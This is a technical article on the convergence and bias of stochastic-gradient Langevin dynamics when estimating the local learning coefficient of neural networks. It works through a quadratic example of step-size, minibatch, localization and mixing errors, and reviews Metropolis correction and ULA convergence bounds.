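# Convergence and bias of stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics in degenerate loss landscapes

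## What SGLD is asked to measure

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is an algorithm for sampling a statistical model's parameters from their posterior, the distribution that Bayesian inference assigns to them given the data. Welling and Teh (2011) introduced it in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* for datasets too large for older samplers, which need every data point at every step. SGLD uses a small random batch per step, so each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary neural-network training, and the method can run on networks with millions of parameters.

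Researchers now also use SGLD to study the shape of the loss around a trained network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed using it to estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. This exponent describes how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance on the loss is tightened. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models whose best parameters form whole curves and surfaces. Interpretability researchers track λ during training because changes in it accompany changes in a network's behaviour, and Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, cite uses on language models of up to 100 million parameters. Exact values of λ are known for only a few simple families of models, so for all others researchers have to rely on the sampler's estimate.

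### The loss and the posterior

Let w be the vector of a model's d parameters, and let p(y|x,w) be the probability that the model gives to output y for input x. For n data points the training loss is the average negative log-likelihood,

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i|x_i,w).

Mean squared error and cross-entropy both have this form. The population loss L(w) is the same average taken over the data distribution. The coefficient λ is defined in terms of L, but a sampler can only evaluate L_n.

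An ordinary posterior is proportional to a prior times exp(−nL_n(w)). LLC estimation changes it in two ways. An inverse temperature β, usually 1/log n, multiplies the loss term and flattens the distribution; for a million data points β is about 0.072. A Gaussian factor then takes the place of the prior and ties the samples to the trained parameters w*. The result is the localized tempered posterior,

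π(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2),

where the localization strength γ acts like the stiffness of a spring anchored at w*.

### From the Langevin diffusion to SGLD

The Langevin diffusion is a continuous random motion W_t with a drift toward higher posterior density and a constant supply of Brownian noise B_t:

dW_t = ½ ∇log π(W_t) dt + dB_t.

The factor ½ balances drift against noise so that π is the stationary distribution. The probability density ρ of W_t satisfies ∂ρ/∂t = ½ ∇·(ρ ∇log(ρ/π)), and the right-hand side is zero when ρ = π, so W_t keeps the distribution π if it starts with it. When W_t starts at a single point such as w*, its distribution approaches π at a speed that depends on the landscape.

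A computer has to take discrete steps. The unadjusted Langevin algorithm (ULA) moves by (ε/2)∇log π(w_k) and adds Gaussian noise of variance ε in every coordinate. The number ε is the step size, and k steps cover a time εk of the diffusion. SGLD is ULA with the loss gradient estimated on a random minibatch B_k of b data points:

w_{k+1} = w_k − (ε/2) [ (nβ/b) Σ_{i∈B_k} ∇ℓ_i(w_k) + γ(w_k − w*) ] + √ε η_k.

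Here ℓ_i(w) = −log p(y_i|x_i,w) is the loss on one data point and η_k is a vector of independent standard normal variables. The factor n/b scales the batch sum up to the size of the dataset.

Welling and Teh designed the method for step sizes ε_k that fall toward zero slowly enough that their sum diverges, but fast enough that the sum of their squares stays finite. The injected noise has variance ε per step. The minibatch noise enters through the drift and has variance (ε/2)²V, where V is the variance of the gradient estimate, so it becomes negligible relative to the injected noise as ε falls. The error from taking discrete steps also vanishes, so the method doesn't need a Metropolis correction, an accept-or-reject step that removes this error but requires a pass over the full dataset.

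LLC estimation keeps ε constant throughout a run instead of following this schedule. Lau and colleagues use values between 2×10⁻⁸ and 5×10⁻⁷ in their tests on deep linear networks. Welling and Teh allowed a constant step size once a Metropolis correction would reject a negligible fraction of proposals, but with a constant step size, taking more steps eliminates neither error. The size of both errors depends on ε and the loss landscape.

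### Volume near a minimum

Take a ball around w* in which no point has a lower population loss than w* itself. Inside it, let V(s) be the volume of the parameters whose excess loss L(w) − L(w*) is below a tolerance s. As s goes to zero,

V(s) ≈ c s^λ (−log s)^(m−1).

This law defines the local learning coefficient λ, a positive rational number, and the multiplicity m, a positive whole number. When m = 1, halving a small tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying a parameter that meets the tighter tolerance takes λ extra bits.

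The bowl w1² + w2² has λ = 1 because the region below tolerance s is a disc of area πs. For w1²w2⁴, the region is a thin cross along the two axes. Its area inside the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1 is 8s^(1/4) − 4s^(1/2). The s^(1/4) term dominates for small s, so λ = 1/4. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the disc's area by the same factor, but shrinks the cross's area by a factor of only about 10.

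If the excess loss is a product of even powers, w1^(2k_1) w2^(2k_2) ..., then λ is the smallest of the numbers 1/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For example, w1²w2⁴ has λ = 1/4 and m = 1, and w1²w2² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The general definition, given in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012), reduces every analytic loss to this case by a change of coordinates called a resolution of singularities. This change stretches volume, which adds a term to the numerators of the fractions 1/(2k_j). A resolution always exists, but finding one for a real network is infeasible.

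The example w1²w2⁴ also shows why the coefficient needs the word "local". Its minima are the points on the two axes, which all have the same loss but not the same λ. On the axis w1 = 0, away from the origin, the loss rises like w1² and λ is 1/2. On the axis w2 = 0, including the origin, λ is 1/4. A stratum is a part of the set of minima on which λ and m are constant, and a ball around a point in one stratum may well contain points of another.

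If the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has only positive eigenvalues at w*, then V(s) is proportional to s^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Curvature changes the constant c but not the exponent. At a degenerate minimum, where at least one eigenvalue is zero, λ is less than d/2. Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth, invertible change of parameters does not change λ. SGLD's estimate at finite length and step size does depend on the choice of parameters, because the injected noise and the Gaussian term that keeps the chain near w* treat all directions alike in the chosen coordinates.

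### Why neural networks have degenerate minima

Networks are degenerate because many weight settings compute the same function. In a linear network with two layers, the output is W_2W_1x for weight matrices W_1 and W_2. Any invertible matrix P gives another pair, PW_1 and W_2P⁻¹, with the same product. Since P can vary continuously, each minimum lies on a surface of constant loss, and the Hessian is zero in directions along that surface. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that with a single layer, the same regression task instead has one isolated, non-degenerate minimum.

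The smallest case has two weights and the output w2w1x. For this fixed architecture, the data determine the shape of the set of minima. If the correct function is x, the excess loss is proportional to (w1w2 − 1)² and the minima form a hyperbola. The loss rises quadratically across the curve and stays flat along it, so λ = 1/2, half the value for a non-degenerate minimum in two parameters. If the correct function is zero, the excess loss is proportional to w1²w2², the minima form two crossing lines, and the multiplicity at the crossing is 2.

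Nonlinear networks have their own sources of degeneracy. With ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. When the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming weights can take any value without affecting the function. Swapping two hidden units also preserves the function, but it produces separate copies of a minimum rather than a flat direction. Watanabe states as a general rule that models with layers or hidden variables are singular, meaning that their parameters do not correspond one-to-one with distributions or that their Fisher information matrix, a measure of how sharply the data distinguish nearby parameters, is not positive definite somewhere.

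### Why the mean excess loss gives λ

The link between volume and sampling takes a few lines. Suppose that L_n equals L near w*, leave out the Gaussian factor, and take m = 1. The volume of parameters with excess loss between s and s + ds is V′(s) ds = cλ s^(λ−1) ds, and the tempered posterior gives each of them the weight exp(−nβs). The mean excess loss is then

E[s] = ∫ s^λ e^(−nβs) ds / ∫ s^(λ−1) e^(−nβs) ds = Γ(λ+1)(nβ)^(−λ−1) / (Γ(λ)(nβ)^(−λ)) = λ/(nβ).

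The integrals can run from zero to infinity because the exponential suppresses everything beyond small s. The last step uses Γ(λ+1) = λΓ(λ). The constant c cancels, so multiplying the mean excess loss by nβ gives λ.

With a million data points, nβ is about 72,400, so a minimum with λ = 100 raises the mean loss by only 0.0014. An error of 0.0001 in that mean changes the estimate of λ by 7.

When the multiplicity is above 1, nβE[s] approaches λ only logarithmically in nβ. For w1²w2² on the same square, V′(s) is exactly s^(−1/2)(−log s), and integration gives nβE[s] = 1/2 − 1/(log(nβ) + 1.96) up to an exponentially small remainder. Here λ is 0.5, but even an exact sampler would give 0.424 at a million data points and 0.462 at a trillion.

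### The estimator and the theorem behind it

The estimator of Lau and colleagues is the same formula with the training loss put in:

λ̂ = nβ ( E_π[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) ), with β = 1/log n.

In practice, an average over the later part of an SGLD run replaces the expectation. For their deep linear networks, they discarded the first 90% of the steps and, to save computation, used the minibatch losses from the gradient steps in place of L_n. When w* comes from training, the same data are used both to find w* and to sample around it. This double use of the data caused no visible harm in their experiments.

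The choice of β goes back to Watanabe, who was after a different quantity. The Bayes free energy F is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model, averaged over its prior, gives to the data, and statisticians compare models by it. He proved that

F = nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability,

where w0 is an optimal parameter and λ and m are the global versions of the two numbers. He then proved that the mean of nL_n under the posterior tempered at β = 1/log n has the same two leading terms, nL_n(w0) + λ log n. That mean, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), estimates F without anyone having to know λ. Lau and colleagues run the relation in the other direction: subtract nL_n(w*), divide by log n, and λ remains.

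Watanabe's theorem has conditions:

- The set of allowed parameters is compact (closed and bounded), has a non-empty interior, and has a boundary given by finitely many analytic functions.
- The prior is the product of a non-negative analytic function and a positive smooth one.
- All optimal parameters give the same distribution p_0, and the log-likelihood ratio f(x,w) = log(p_0(x)/p(x|w)) depends analytically on w.
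- Near the optimum, the mean of f is at least a positive constant times the mean of f², a condition known as relatively finite variance.

Hitchcock and Hoogland restate the result for a bounded neighbourhood of w*. Under these conditions, the estimator is asymptotically unbiased as n grows. The local version also requires w* to be at least as degenerate as every other minimum in the neighbourhood. In the example w1²w2⁴, a ball around a point with λ = 1/2 has a volume exponent of 1/4 if it reaches the other axis.

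Relatively finite variance holds whenever the model can represent the true distribution exactly. It can fail when the model is singular and cannot represent that distribution, which is the usual situation for a network trained on real data. Lau and colleagues say they do not know how reasonable the assumption is in that case. ReLU networks do not meet the analyticity condition as written because they have kinks. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a violation removes the guarantee but does not show that the estimate is wrong.

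Compactness is the more awkward condition, because the estimator itself violates it. Its Gaussian factor gives positive weight to every point in parameter space. If γ stays fixed while n grows, the loss term in π grows without limit and the Gaussian term does not, so the mass of π must eventually move to the lowest and most degenerate minima, however far they are from w*. The large-n limit that the theorem relies on is then no longer local. The Gaussian also confines π only weakly at the values of γ in use. With γ = 1, which Lau and colleagues use in most of their experiments, the Gaussian alone permits a standard deviation of 1 in each flat direction, which over a million flat directions adds up to a typical distance of 1,000. Lau and colleagues state that their estimator recovers the leading terms of the free energy of the Gaussian-localized problem, with some coefficient λ̃, and they only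 conjecture that λ̃ equals λ under conditions on γ yet to be found. Hitchcock and Hoogland, who use the same Gaussian, place their own experiments outside the theorem for the same reason.

Even when every condition is met, the estimate has a random error that comes from the dataset, so longer sampling cannot reduce it. In *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (the title uses the algebraic geometers' name for λ), Imai (2019) derives from Watanabe's expansion that this error is of order 1/√(log n) for singular models. Lau and colleagues give the relative error as U_n/√(2λ log n), where U_n is a random variable. If U_n is of order one, the relative error at a million data points is about 19% for λ = 1 and 2% for λ = 100, so it is largest in toy models, where λ is small. Imai tested a closely related estimator, which estimates λ from the variance of the log-likelihood instead of its mean,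 on a mixture of two normal distributions with a known λ of 0.75. Over 1,000 simulated datasets of each size, the average estimate improved from 0.835 at n = 50 to 0.764 at n = 1,000, but the standard deviation stayed at 0.14, close to a fifth of λ.

### Bias of the estimator and bias of the sampler

Let λ_π be the value of nβ(E_π[L_n] − L_n(w*)) under exact sampling from the localized tempered posterior. The estimator's bias is λ_π − λ, which would remain even with a perfect sampler and unlimited computing time. (Statisticians would average this difference over datasets, which removes the zero-mean part of the random error above.) The sampler's bias is the SGLD estimate, averaged over the randomness of the run, minus λ_π. It depends on ε, b, the number of steps and the starting point.

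The total error is the sum of these two errors, which can have opposite signs. Lau and colleagues found that too small a step size leads to underestimates, because the chain has not reached equilibrium, and too large a step size leads to overestimates. An intermediate step size may give the right answer because the errors cancel. Agreement with a known λ, which they report for deep linear networks, therefore bounds the total error but not each part.

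A chain can leave the neighbourhood of w* because of a problem with either the target or the sampler. If π has much of its mass elsewhere, the sampler is correctly following a target that is poorly suited to the task. If π has little mass in the region the chain moved to, the move is a sampling error.

Five things, then, can separate the computed number from λ:

- The target differs from the ideal, since finite n, the Gaussian factor, the multiplicity and the particular dataset all move λ_π away from λ.
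- A finite step size gives the chain a stationary distribution other than π, or none at all where gradients grow too fast.
- Minibatch noise adds random motion on top of the injected noise, and the drift does not compensate for it.
- Too few steps from a start at w*, the bottom of the loss, produce an average over losses that are still rising, and so an estimate that is too low.
- The chain may end up in the wrong region, either along the set of minima in a stratum with a different λ or across a barrier in another basin.

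## A case where every error can be computed: the quadratic minimum

For a quadratic loss, four of these five errors have exact formulas, and the fifth cannot occur because the loss has a single minimum. The example has one parameter w, the loss L(w) = hw²/2 with curvature h > 0, and a chain that starts at the minimum, w* = 0. Setting L_n = L leaves out the randomness of the dataset. The minimum is non-degenerate, so the correct estimate is λ = 1/2 for every value of h.

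### From the update rule to the estimate

The localized tempered posterior is proportional to exp(−Aw²/2), where A = nβh + γ. It is a normal distribution with variance 1/A. The gradient on a minibatch of b data points is hw + ξ, where ξ is random with mean zero and variance s²/b. Here s² is the variance of the gradient from one data point to another, and the calculation treats it as the same at every w. The SGLD update becomes

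w_{k+1} = (1 − εA/2) w_k − (ε/2) nβ ξ_k + √ε η_k.

The three terms on the right are independent, so their variances add. If v_k is the variance of w after k steps, then

v_{k+1} = (1 − εA/2)² v_k + ε + ε²(nβ)²s²/(4b).

Each step multiplies the existing variance by a constant and adds a constant amount. Setting v_{k+1} = v_k gives the stationary variance v_∞, and since v_0 = 0, the variance after k steps is v_∞ times 1 − (1 − εA/2)^(2k). The mean loss is hv_k/2. Multiplying it by nβ gives the expected value of the estimate at step k:

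λ̂_k = ½ × [nβh/A] × [1 + ε(nβ)²s²/(4b)] × [1/(1 − εA/4)] × [1 − (1 − εA/2)^(2k)].

The first bracket is the localization factor, which is below 1 because the Gaussian term keeps the samples closer to w* than the loss alone would. It is the estimator's bias, and the other three brackets together are the sampler's bias.

The second bracket is the minibatch noise factor. It is above 1 whenever the gradient differs between data points, and it grows in proportion to ε/b. The step size factor, which comes next, also raises the estimate. A discrete step uses the slope at its starting point throughout and overshoots, so it removes less variance than the continuous diffusion does in the same time.

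The last bracket is a factor that lowers the estimate because mixing is unfinished. For small steps it is close to 1 − exp(−εAk), so the variance approaches its final value over roughly 1/(εA) steps. An estimate averaged over part of a run contains the mean of this factor over the recorded steps.

These formulas also give the limit of stability. When εA exceeds 4, the multiplier 1 − εA/2 is below −1, so each step throws the chain across the minimum to a point farther away on average, and the variance grows exponentially. Between 2 and 4 the chain still overshoots at every step but has a stationary distribution. (For losses that are not quadratic, the effect of a finite step has no such simple formula.)

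### One step size for sharp and soft directions

With a million data points, as before, nβ ≈ 72,400. If γ = 1, a sharp direction with h = 1 has A ≈ 72,400, and a soft direction with h = 10⁻⁴ has A ≈ 8.2.

With full gradients (s² = 0), the sharp direction diverges above ε ≈ 5.5×10⁻⁵. At ε = 6×10⁻⁵, the variance grows by 37% per step. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the chain is stable but overestimates the coefficient by about 22%, and at ε = 10⁻⁶ by about 2%.

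The step size is far below the soft direction's stability limit, but this direction mixes slowly. At ε = 10⁻⁶ its variance has a relaxation time of about 121,000 steps, so after 50,000 steps it has reached only 34% of its equilibrium value. If the estimate averaged over the whole run instead of using the end, the factor for incomplete mixing would be 0.18. Localization multiplies the result by a further 0.88, because γ is not negligible next to nβh ≈ 7.2.

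Minibatches make the choice of ε much harder. If the model can represent the true distribution, s² equals h at the best parameter by a standard identity. For example, in linear regression with one weight and unit noise, both equal the mean square of the input. (The gradient variance there also changes with w, but for Gaussian inputs and b = 500 this alters the term εA/4 by only 0.4%.) With b = 500 and s² = h = 1, the noise factor at ε = 10⁻⁶ is about 3.6.

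The table gives the expected estimate after 50,000 steps, with s² = h in the minibatch columns. Every entry should be 0.5.

| Step size ε | Sharp direction, full gradients | Sharp direction, b = 500 | Soft direction, b = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.610 | 16.6 | 0.433 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.509 | 1.84 | 0.148 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.501 | 0.632 | 0.018 |

A step size near 10⁻⁵ is a tolerable compromise with full gradients, but no row of the table is acceptable with minibatches. Keeping the minibatch noise error in the sharp direction below 10% requires ε to be at most 3.8×10⁻⁸. At that step size, the variance in the soft direction takes about 9.5 million steps to come within 5% of its equilibrium value.

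When s² = h, the noise term is nβ/b times as large as εA/4, the term that causes the step size error. The ratio is 145 here, so with small batches the chain can be far from unstable and still give a badly inflated estimate.

The formula assumes a fresh random batch at every step. Lau and colleagues instead shuffle the dataset once and cycle through fixed batches, so the errors ξ_k sum to zero over each pass through the data, which takes 2,000 steps with these numbers. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the position along the sharp direction depends almost entirely on the last few tens of steps, so nearly all of the noise remains there, while most of it cancels along the soft direction.

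### Errors that cancel in the total

In d dimensions, the quadratic loss is a sum of terms h_i w_i²/2 in the coordinates given by the Hessian's eigenvectors. Rotating to these coordinates changes neither the injected noise nor the Gaussian term. Minibatch noise can be correlated between directions, but the mean loss depends only on the variance of each w_i, and each variance follows the recursion above separately. The expected estimate is therefore the sum of the one-dimensional estimates, with h and s² replaced by h_i and the gradient variance s_i² for each direction.

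This sum can be nearly correct even when every term in it is wrong. With 5 sharp and 19 soft directions and the same curvatures as before, the true coefficient is 24/2 = 12. At ε = 10⁻⁶, with b = 500 and 50,000 steps, each sharp direction contributes 1.84 and each soft one 0.148, for a total of 12.03. The total is off by 0.3%, although each sharp contribution is too high by a factor of 3.7 and each soft one is too low by a factor of 3.4.

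Running this chain longer makes the estimate worse. The total rises from 13.9 after 100,000 steps to 17.6 at equilibrium. The balance between the errors also depends on the mixture of curvatures, so a step size tuned on a model with known λ may not suit another model. A correct total is much stronger evidence if it stays correct as ε, b and k vary one at a time.

The tests on deep linear networks barely test the noise factor, one of the four factors. Lau and colleagues generated these networks' outputs without noise, so every data point has zero gradient at the true parameter, and s² = 0. With unit noise in the outputs, their settings for a million data points would give a noise factor between 1.05 and 1.26 in a direction with h = 1, and a larger one in sharper directions.

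### A soft count of eigenvalues

At equilibrium, and with ε small enough that the step size and noise factors are close to 1, only localization remains:

λ_π = ½ Σ h_i / (h_i + γ/(nβ)).

Each term of the sum is close to 1 if the eigenvalue h_i is far above γ/(nβ), ½ if the two are equal, and close to 0 if h_i is far below. The sum is therefore a soft count of the Hessian eigenvalues above γ/(nβ), and the estimate is half the sum. In ridge regression, statisticians use the same sum as the effective number of parameters.

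For γ = 1 and a million data points, the threshold is 1.4×10⁻⁵. A thousand directions with eigenvalue h = 10⁻⁵ would then contribute 210 to the estimate instead of 500. If γ stays fixed as n grows, the threshold falls toward zero, and the contribution of each positive eigenvalue approaches its full value of 1/2.

Exactly flat directions add nothing to the sum, which is correct when the minima form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically away from it. A quartic direction also has h = 0 but should contribute 1/4, so counting Hessian eigenvalues omits this contribution.

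In a short run, the threshold depends on the length of the run instead of γ. A direction with A well below 1/(εk) reaches a variance of only about εk, whatever the value of γ. When γ is much smaller than 1/(εk), eigenvalues count only if they are above roughly 1/(εk·nβ). The deep linear network runs of Lau and colleagues have εk between 0.001 and 0.005 with γ = 1. This puts the threshold 200 to 1,000 times above γ/(nβ), so γ has almost no effect on the result in the quadratic model. Doubling the number of steps halves the threshold, which brings in more directions unless the spectrum has a gap there.

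Larger networks make this worse. Lau and colleagues report that larger models tend to need smaller step sizes for numerical stability, and that they compensate with longer chains. Between their networks of about a thousand parameters and those of 10 million or more, the step size ε fell by a factor of 25 but the number of steps k rose by a factor of only 5, so the simulated time εk fell from 0.005 to 0.001.

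Their runs on ResNet18, an image classifier, lasted up to 3,000 steps at ε = 2×10⁻⁷. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the corresponding curvature threshold is about 0.36, compared with 0.0002 from γ alone. A trained ResNet's loss is not quadratic, but directions with curvature well below the 0.36 threshold would be far from equilibrium if a quadratic described them.

### Published analyses of the same case

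Three groups have solved versions of this problem for untempered posteriors. Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, used a normal distribution with unknown mean. Their exact stationary variance contains the same noise and step size factors as the formula above with β = 1. Their stability condition, εA < 2 in the notation used here, is stricter than necessary, because overshooting starts at εA = 2 but divergence starts at εA = 4. They also found that SGLD gets the posterior mean exactly right at any stable step size, but this does not help with estimating λ, because the estimate depends on the variance.

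*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) approximated the discrete chain by a continuous process. It assumed a quadratic loss, Gaussian gradient noise with constant covariance, and steps small enough for the approximation to hold. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which has no injected noise, its predicted covariances closely matched those from simulations of linear regression on a wine-quality dataset.

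For SGLD at a constant step size, they concluded that the chain generally overestimates the posterior covariance. Their analysis has no step size factor and no divergence, because both come from taking discrete steps. Their printed noise term also appears to contain an error. Its coefficient is εN/(2S), for N data points and batch size S, but their update rule gives εN²/(4S), which matches the formula above. For a million data points, the printed coefficient is too small by a factor of 500,000.

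Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018) give the most complete treatment in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. They derived exact stationary covariances for Bayesian linear regression in any number of dimensions and separated the constant part of the gradient noise from the part that changes with position. For one dimension, they also gave the variance after a finite number of steps starting from the minimum, and this variance contains the unfinished mixing factor.

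Their main conclusion is that if the step size is set in proportion to 1/N, as is common, the variance of SGLD levels off at a constant as N grows, while the posterior variance shrinks like 1/N. The chain then behaves like stochastic gradient descent. The noise factor explains this, because if ε is proportional to 1/(nβ), the term ε(nβ)²s²/(4b) grows in proportion to nβ/b. For a fixed batch size, a larger dataset therefore makes the relative error worse. *The True Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Nagapetyan, Duncan and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations of a Gaussian model in which errors grow very large unless εN²/b, the same combination of quantities as in the noise term, is about 1.

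Nagapetyan and colleagues also found that, for a fixed amount of computation, the error stayed roughly constant however they traded step size against batch size. The formula gives the same result for small batches, because doubling b allows twice the step size and half as many steps, each requiring twice the computation. When s² = h, using minibatches instead of full gradients reduces the computation needed for the same relative error in the sharp direction by a factor of about 1/β. That factor is about 1 for an untempered posterior, which means no saving, and about 14 for β = 1/log n with a million data points.

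In *On the Computational Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026) reject the earlier finding that the amount of computation needed does not depend on batch size, and attribute it to bounds that were not sharp enough. But in their formulas for small batches, batch size appears only in the difference between dataset size and batch size, so the dependence is weak when batches are a small part of the data.

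They report much larger savings in a one-dimensional Gaussian model with 100,000 data points and b = 50, where SGLD needed about 1.9 million gradient evaluations to estimate the mean of x² and the full-gradient chain needed 120 million. With 100 data points, the full-gradient chain needed fewer evaluations than SGLD. Their theorems do not cover x², which grows too fast, so this part of the comparison is only numerical.

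Savings of this size do not extend to estimating λ. The target was an error of 0.001 in the mean of x², but the posterior variance in that model is about 1.4×10⁻⁷ at 100,000 data points, so a chain can meet the target without resolving the posterior's width. LLC estimation multiplies the mean loss by nβ, so it needs an error that is small relative to the posterior variance.

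## Step-size bias and the missing Metropolis correction

ULA holds the gradient fixed during each step, which inflates the variance at a quadratic minimum and causes bias for other losses too. The localized tempered posterior is π ∝ exp(−U), with U(w) = nβL_n(w) + γ|w − w*|²/2. If w has distribution π before a ULA step, it has a slightly different distribution afterwards. So if the chain converges, it converges to a different distribution, π_ε. More steps then bring it closer to π_ε but do not remove the gap between π_ε and π. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this gap as built into the transition rule.

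### How the Metropolis correction works

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) removes this bias at any step size. It treats the ULA step from w to w′ as a proposal, accepts it with probability min(1, r), and otherwise stays at w. The ratio is

r = π(w′) q(w|w′) / (π(w) q(w′|w)),

where q(w′|w) is the normal density of a ULA step from w to w′. At equilibrium, probability flows from w to w′ at the rate π(w) q(w′|w) min(1, r), which equals the smaller of π(w) q(w′|w) and π(w′) q(w|w′). Exchanging w and w′ does not change this rate. The flows in the two directions therefore cancel, and π is stationary.

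Putting in the normal densities gives

log r = U(w) − U(w′) + ½(w′ − w)·(∇U(w) + ∇U(w′)) − (ε/8)(|∇U(w′)|² − |∇U(w)|²).

For U = Aw²/2, every term except the last cancels, which leaves log r = −(εA²/8)(w′² − w²). MALA therefore accepts every move toward the minimum and rejects some moves away from it, which removes ULA's excess variance.

For years statisticians treated the correction as nearly compulsory. Dalalyan (2014), in *Theoretical guarantees for approximate sampling from smooth and log-concave densities*, traces this to a 1996 paper by Roberts and Tweedie, who advised avoiding ULA or using it with great caution because a badly chosen step size can make the chain diverge even when the diffusion converges quickly. Later research concentrated on MALA. The corrected chain also needs less computation when high accuracy matters. Vempala and Wibisono (2019), in *Rapid Convergence of the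 Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, prove a bound on the number of ULA steps that grows like 1/δ for a target error δ. They cite a result by Mangoubi and Vishnoi in which MALA needs only about log(1/δ) steps, given a start close to π and bounds on the third and fourth derivatives of U.

The Metropolis correction is less attractive for LLC estimation, which needs an accuracy of a few percent in a very large number of dimensions. In the sharp direction of the quadratic example (h = 1, A ≈ 72,400), ULA with full gradients overestimates λ by 1.8% at ε = 10⁻⁶, and the percentage stays the same however many such directions there are. MALA accepts or rejects the whole parameter vector at once, so small discrepancies in all directions add up in log r. With a million such directions and the same ε, the first proposal from w* has log r ≈ −655, and MALA would in practice never leave its starting point.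 It would need ε near 4×10⁻⁸ to move. Even at equilibrium, MALA would accept only about 1.5% of proposals at ε = 10⁻⁶, because log r is roughly normal with variance d(εA)³/16 and a mean of minus half that.

### Why SGLD leaves it out

The ratio r contains U(w′) − U(w), so each accept/reject decision needs the loss on all n data points. With a million data points and b = 500, evaluating the full loss once processes as much data as 2,000 SGLD steps. The proposal can use a minibatch gradient, provided the reverse density q(w|w′) uses the same batch, but computing the loss difference still requires all n points.

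Estimating the difference on a minibatch reduces the computation but adds noise. In a single direction with gradient variance s² = 1, the estimate of nβ(L_n(w′) − L_n(w)) from b = 500 fresh data points has variance ε(nβ)²s²/b ≈ 10.5 at ε = 10⁻⁶. Its standard deviation is therefore 3.2, compared with about 0.005 for the exact log r at equilibrium. The noise does not average out over many steps because the acceptance probability is nonlinear in the estimate, so the chain again has the wrong stationary distribution.

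If the noise is normal with a known variance σ², subtracting σ²/2 from the estimated log r restores π as the stationary distribution. But this lowers the acceptance rate to about 10% for one such direction and about 3 in 10 million for ten. A batch large enough to avoid this would remove SGLD's computational advantage. SGLD users therefore rely on a small ε, and theorems about ULA are the natural place to look for how small it must be.

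### The guarantee for strongly log-concave targets

These theorems bound the distance between π and the distribution μ_k of the chain after k steps. Nearly all assume that the eigenvalues of the Hessian of U are bounded in absolute value by a constant M throughout parameter space. The loss of a linear network with two or more layers violates this assumption, and the next section describes the consequences. The original papers write the noise variance as 2h, so their h is ε/2, and the constants below are converted to ε.

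The easiest case is a strongly log-concave target, where every eigenvalue of the Hessian of U is at least a > 0. Dalalyan (2017), in *Further and stronger analogy between sampling and optimization*, measures error by the Wasserstein distance W₂. To compute it, pair the draws from one distribution with draws from the other so that the mean squared distance within pairs is as small as possible, and take the square root of that mean. For ε ≤ 4/(a + M),

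W₂(μ_k, π) ≤ (1 − aε/2)^k W₂(μ_0, π) + 1.29 (M/a) √(εd).

The first term is the effect of the starting point and the second is the step-size bias. The proof balances a small error per step against a steady contraction:

1. Start a Langevin diffusion W_t from π and run it alongside the ULA chain w_k, using the same Brownian noise for both. The diffusion has distribution π at all times, so the root mean square of the gap Δ_k = W_{εk} − w_k is an upper bound on W₂(μ_k, π).
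2. Subtract one update from the other. The noise cancels, and the new gap is Δ_k − (ε/2)(∇U(w_k + Δ_k) − ∇U(w_k)) minus a local error. The local error is half the integral, over the step, of the change in the diffusion's gradient since the step began.
3. The curvature between the two positions lies between a and M, so the part without the local error has length at most (1 − aε/2)|Δ_k|.
4. Within a step the diffusion moves a distance of order √(εd), so its gradient changes by at most about M√(εd). Over a step of length ε, this gives a local error of order Mε√(εd). The exact constant is 0.64.
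5. The gap stops growing once the contraction removes as much per step as the local error adds. Dividing 0.64Mε√(εd) by aε/2 gives the second term of the bound.

Durmus and Moulines had already proved a W₂ bound of this type. In a numerical example with a = 4 and M = 5, Dalalyan's version requires less than a fifth as many steps. *Non-asymptotic convergence analysis for the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2015), also by Durmus and Moulines, instead uses total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Dalalyan's 2014 paper also uses total variation. For an error δ, its bound requires on the order of d³/δ² steps from a normal starting distribution, or d/δ² from a start already close to π.

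Step 5 is wasteful because it adds the local errors as though they all pointed the same way. Pedrotti and Whalley (2026), in *Wasserstein mixing time of the unadjusted Langevin algorithm*, split each one into a part that cancels against the next step and a random part with mean zero given the past. A sum of k such random parts grows like √k instead of k. With κ = M/a and ε ≤ 2/M, their bound on the bias is

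W₂(π_ε, π) ≤ 3ε √(κMd).

The bias is now proportional to ε instead of √ε, without any assumption on third derivatives. The dependence on ε and d cannot be improved, because it is tight for normal targets. *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2026) builds on this argument to bound the bias of SGLD.

Pedrotti and Whalley's bound is a large improvement on Dalalyan's, but it is still far above the actual error in a case like the quadratic example. With one direction where h = 1, one exactly flat direction, γ = 1, a million data points and ε = 10⁻⁶, Dalalyan's bias term is about 130 and theirs is 0.31, while the true W₂ distance is 0.000034.

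### What a zero eigenvalue does to the proof

In an exactly flat direction of U, a = 0 and the contraction in step 3 disappears. Local errors then accumulate for as long as the chain runs, so the bound grows with k. If L_n is convex, the Gaussian term of the localized posterior restores the contraction by raising the smallest eigenvalue to γ. However, the resulting condition number κ is about 72,400 in the two-direction example, which is why the bounds there are so loose.

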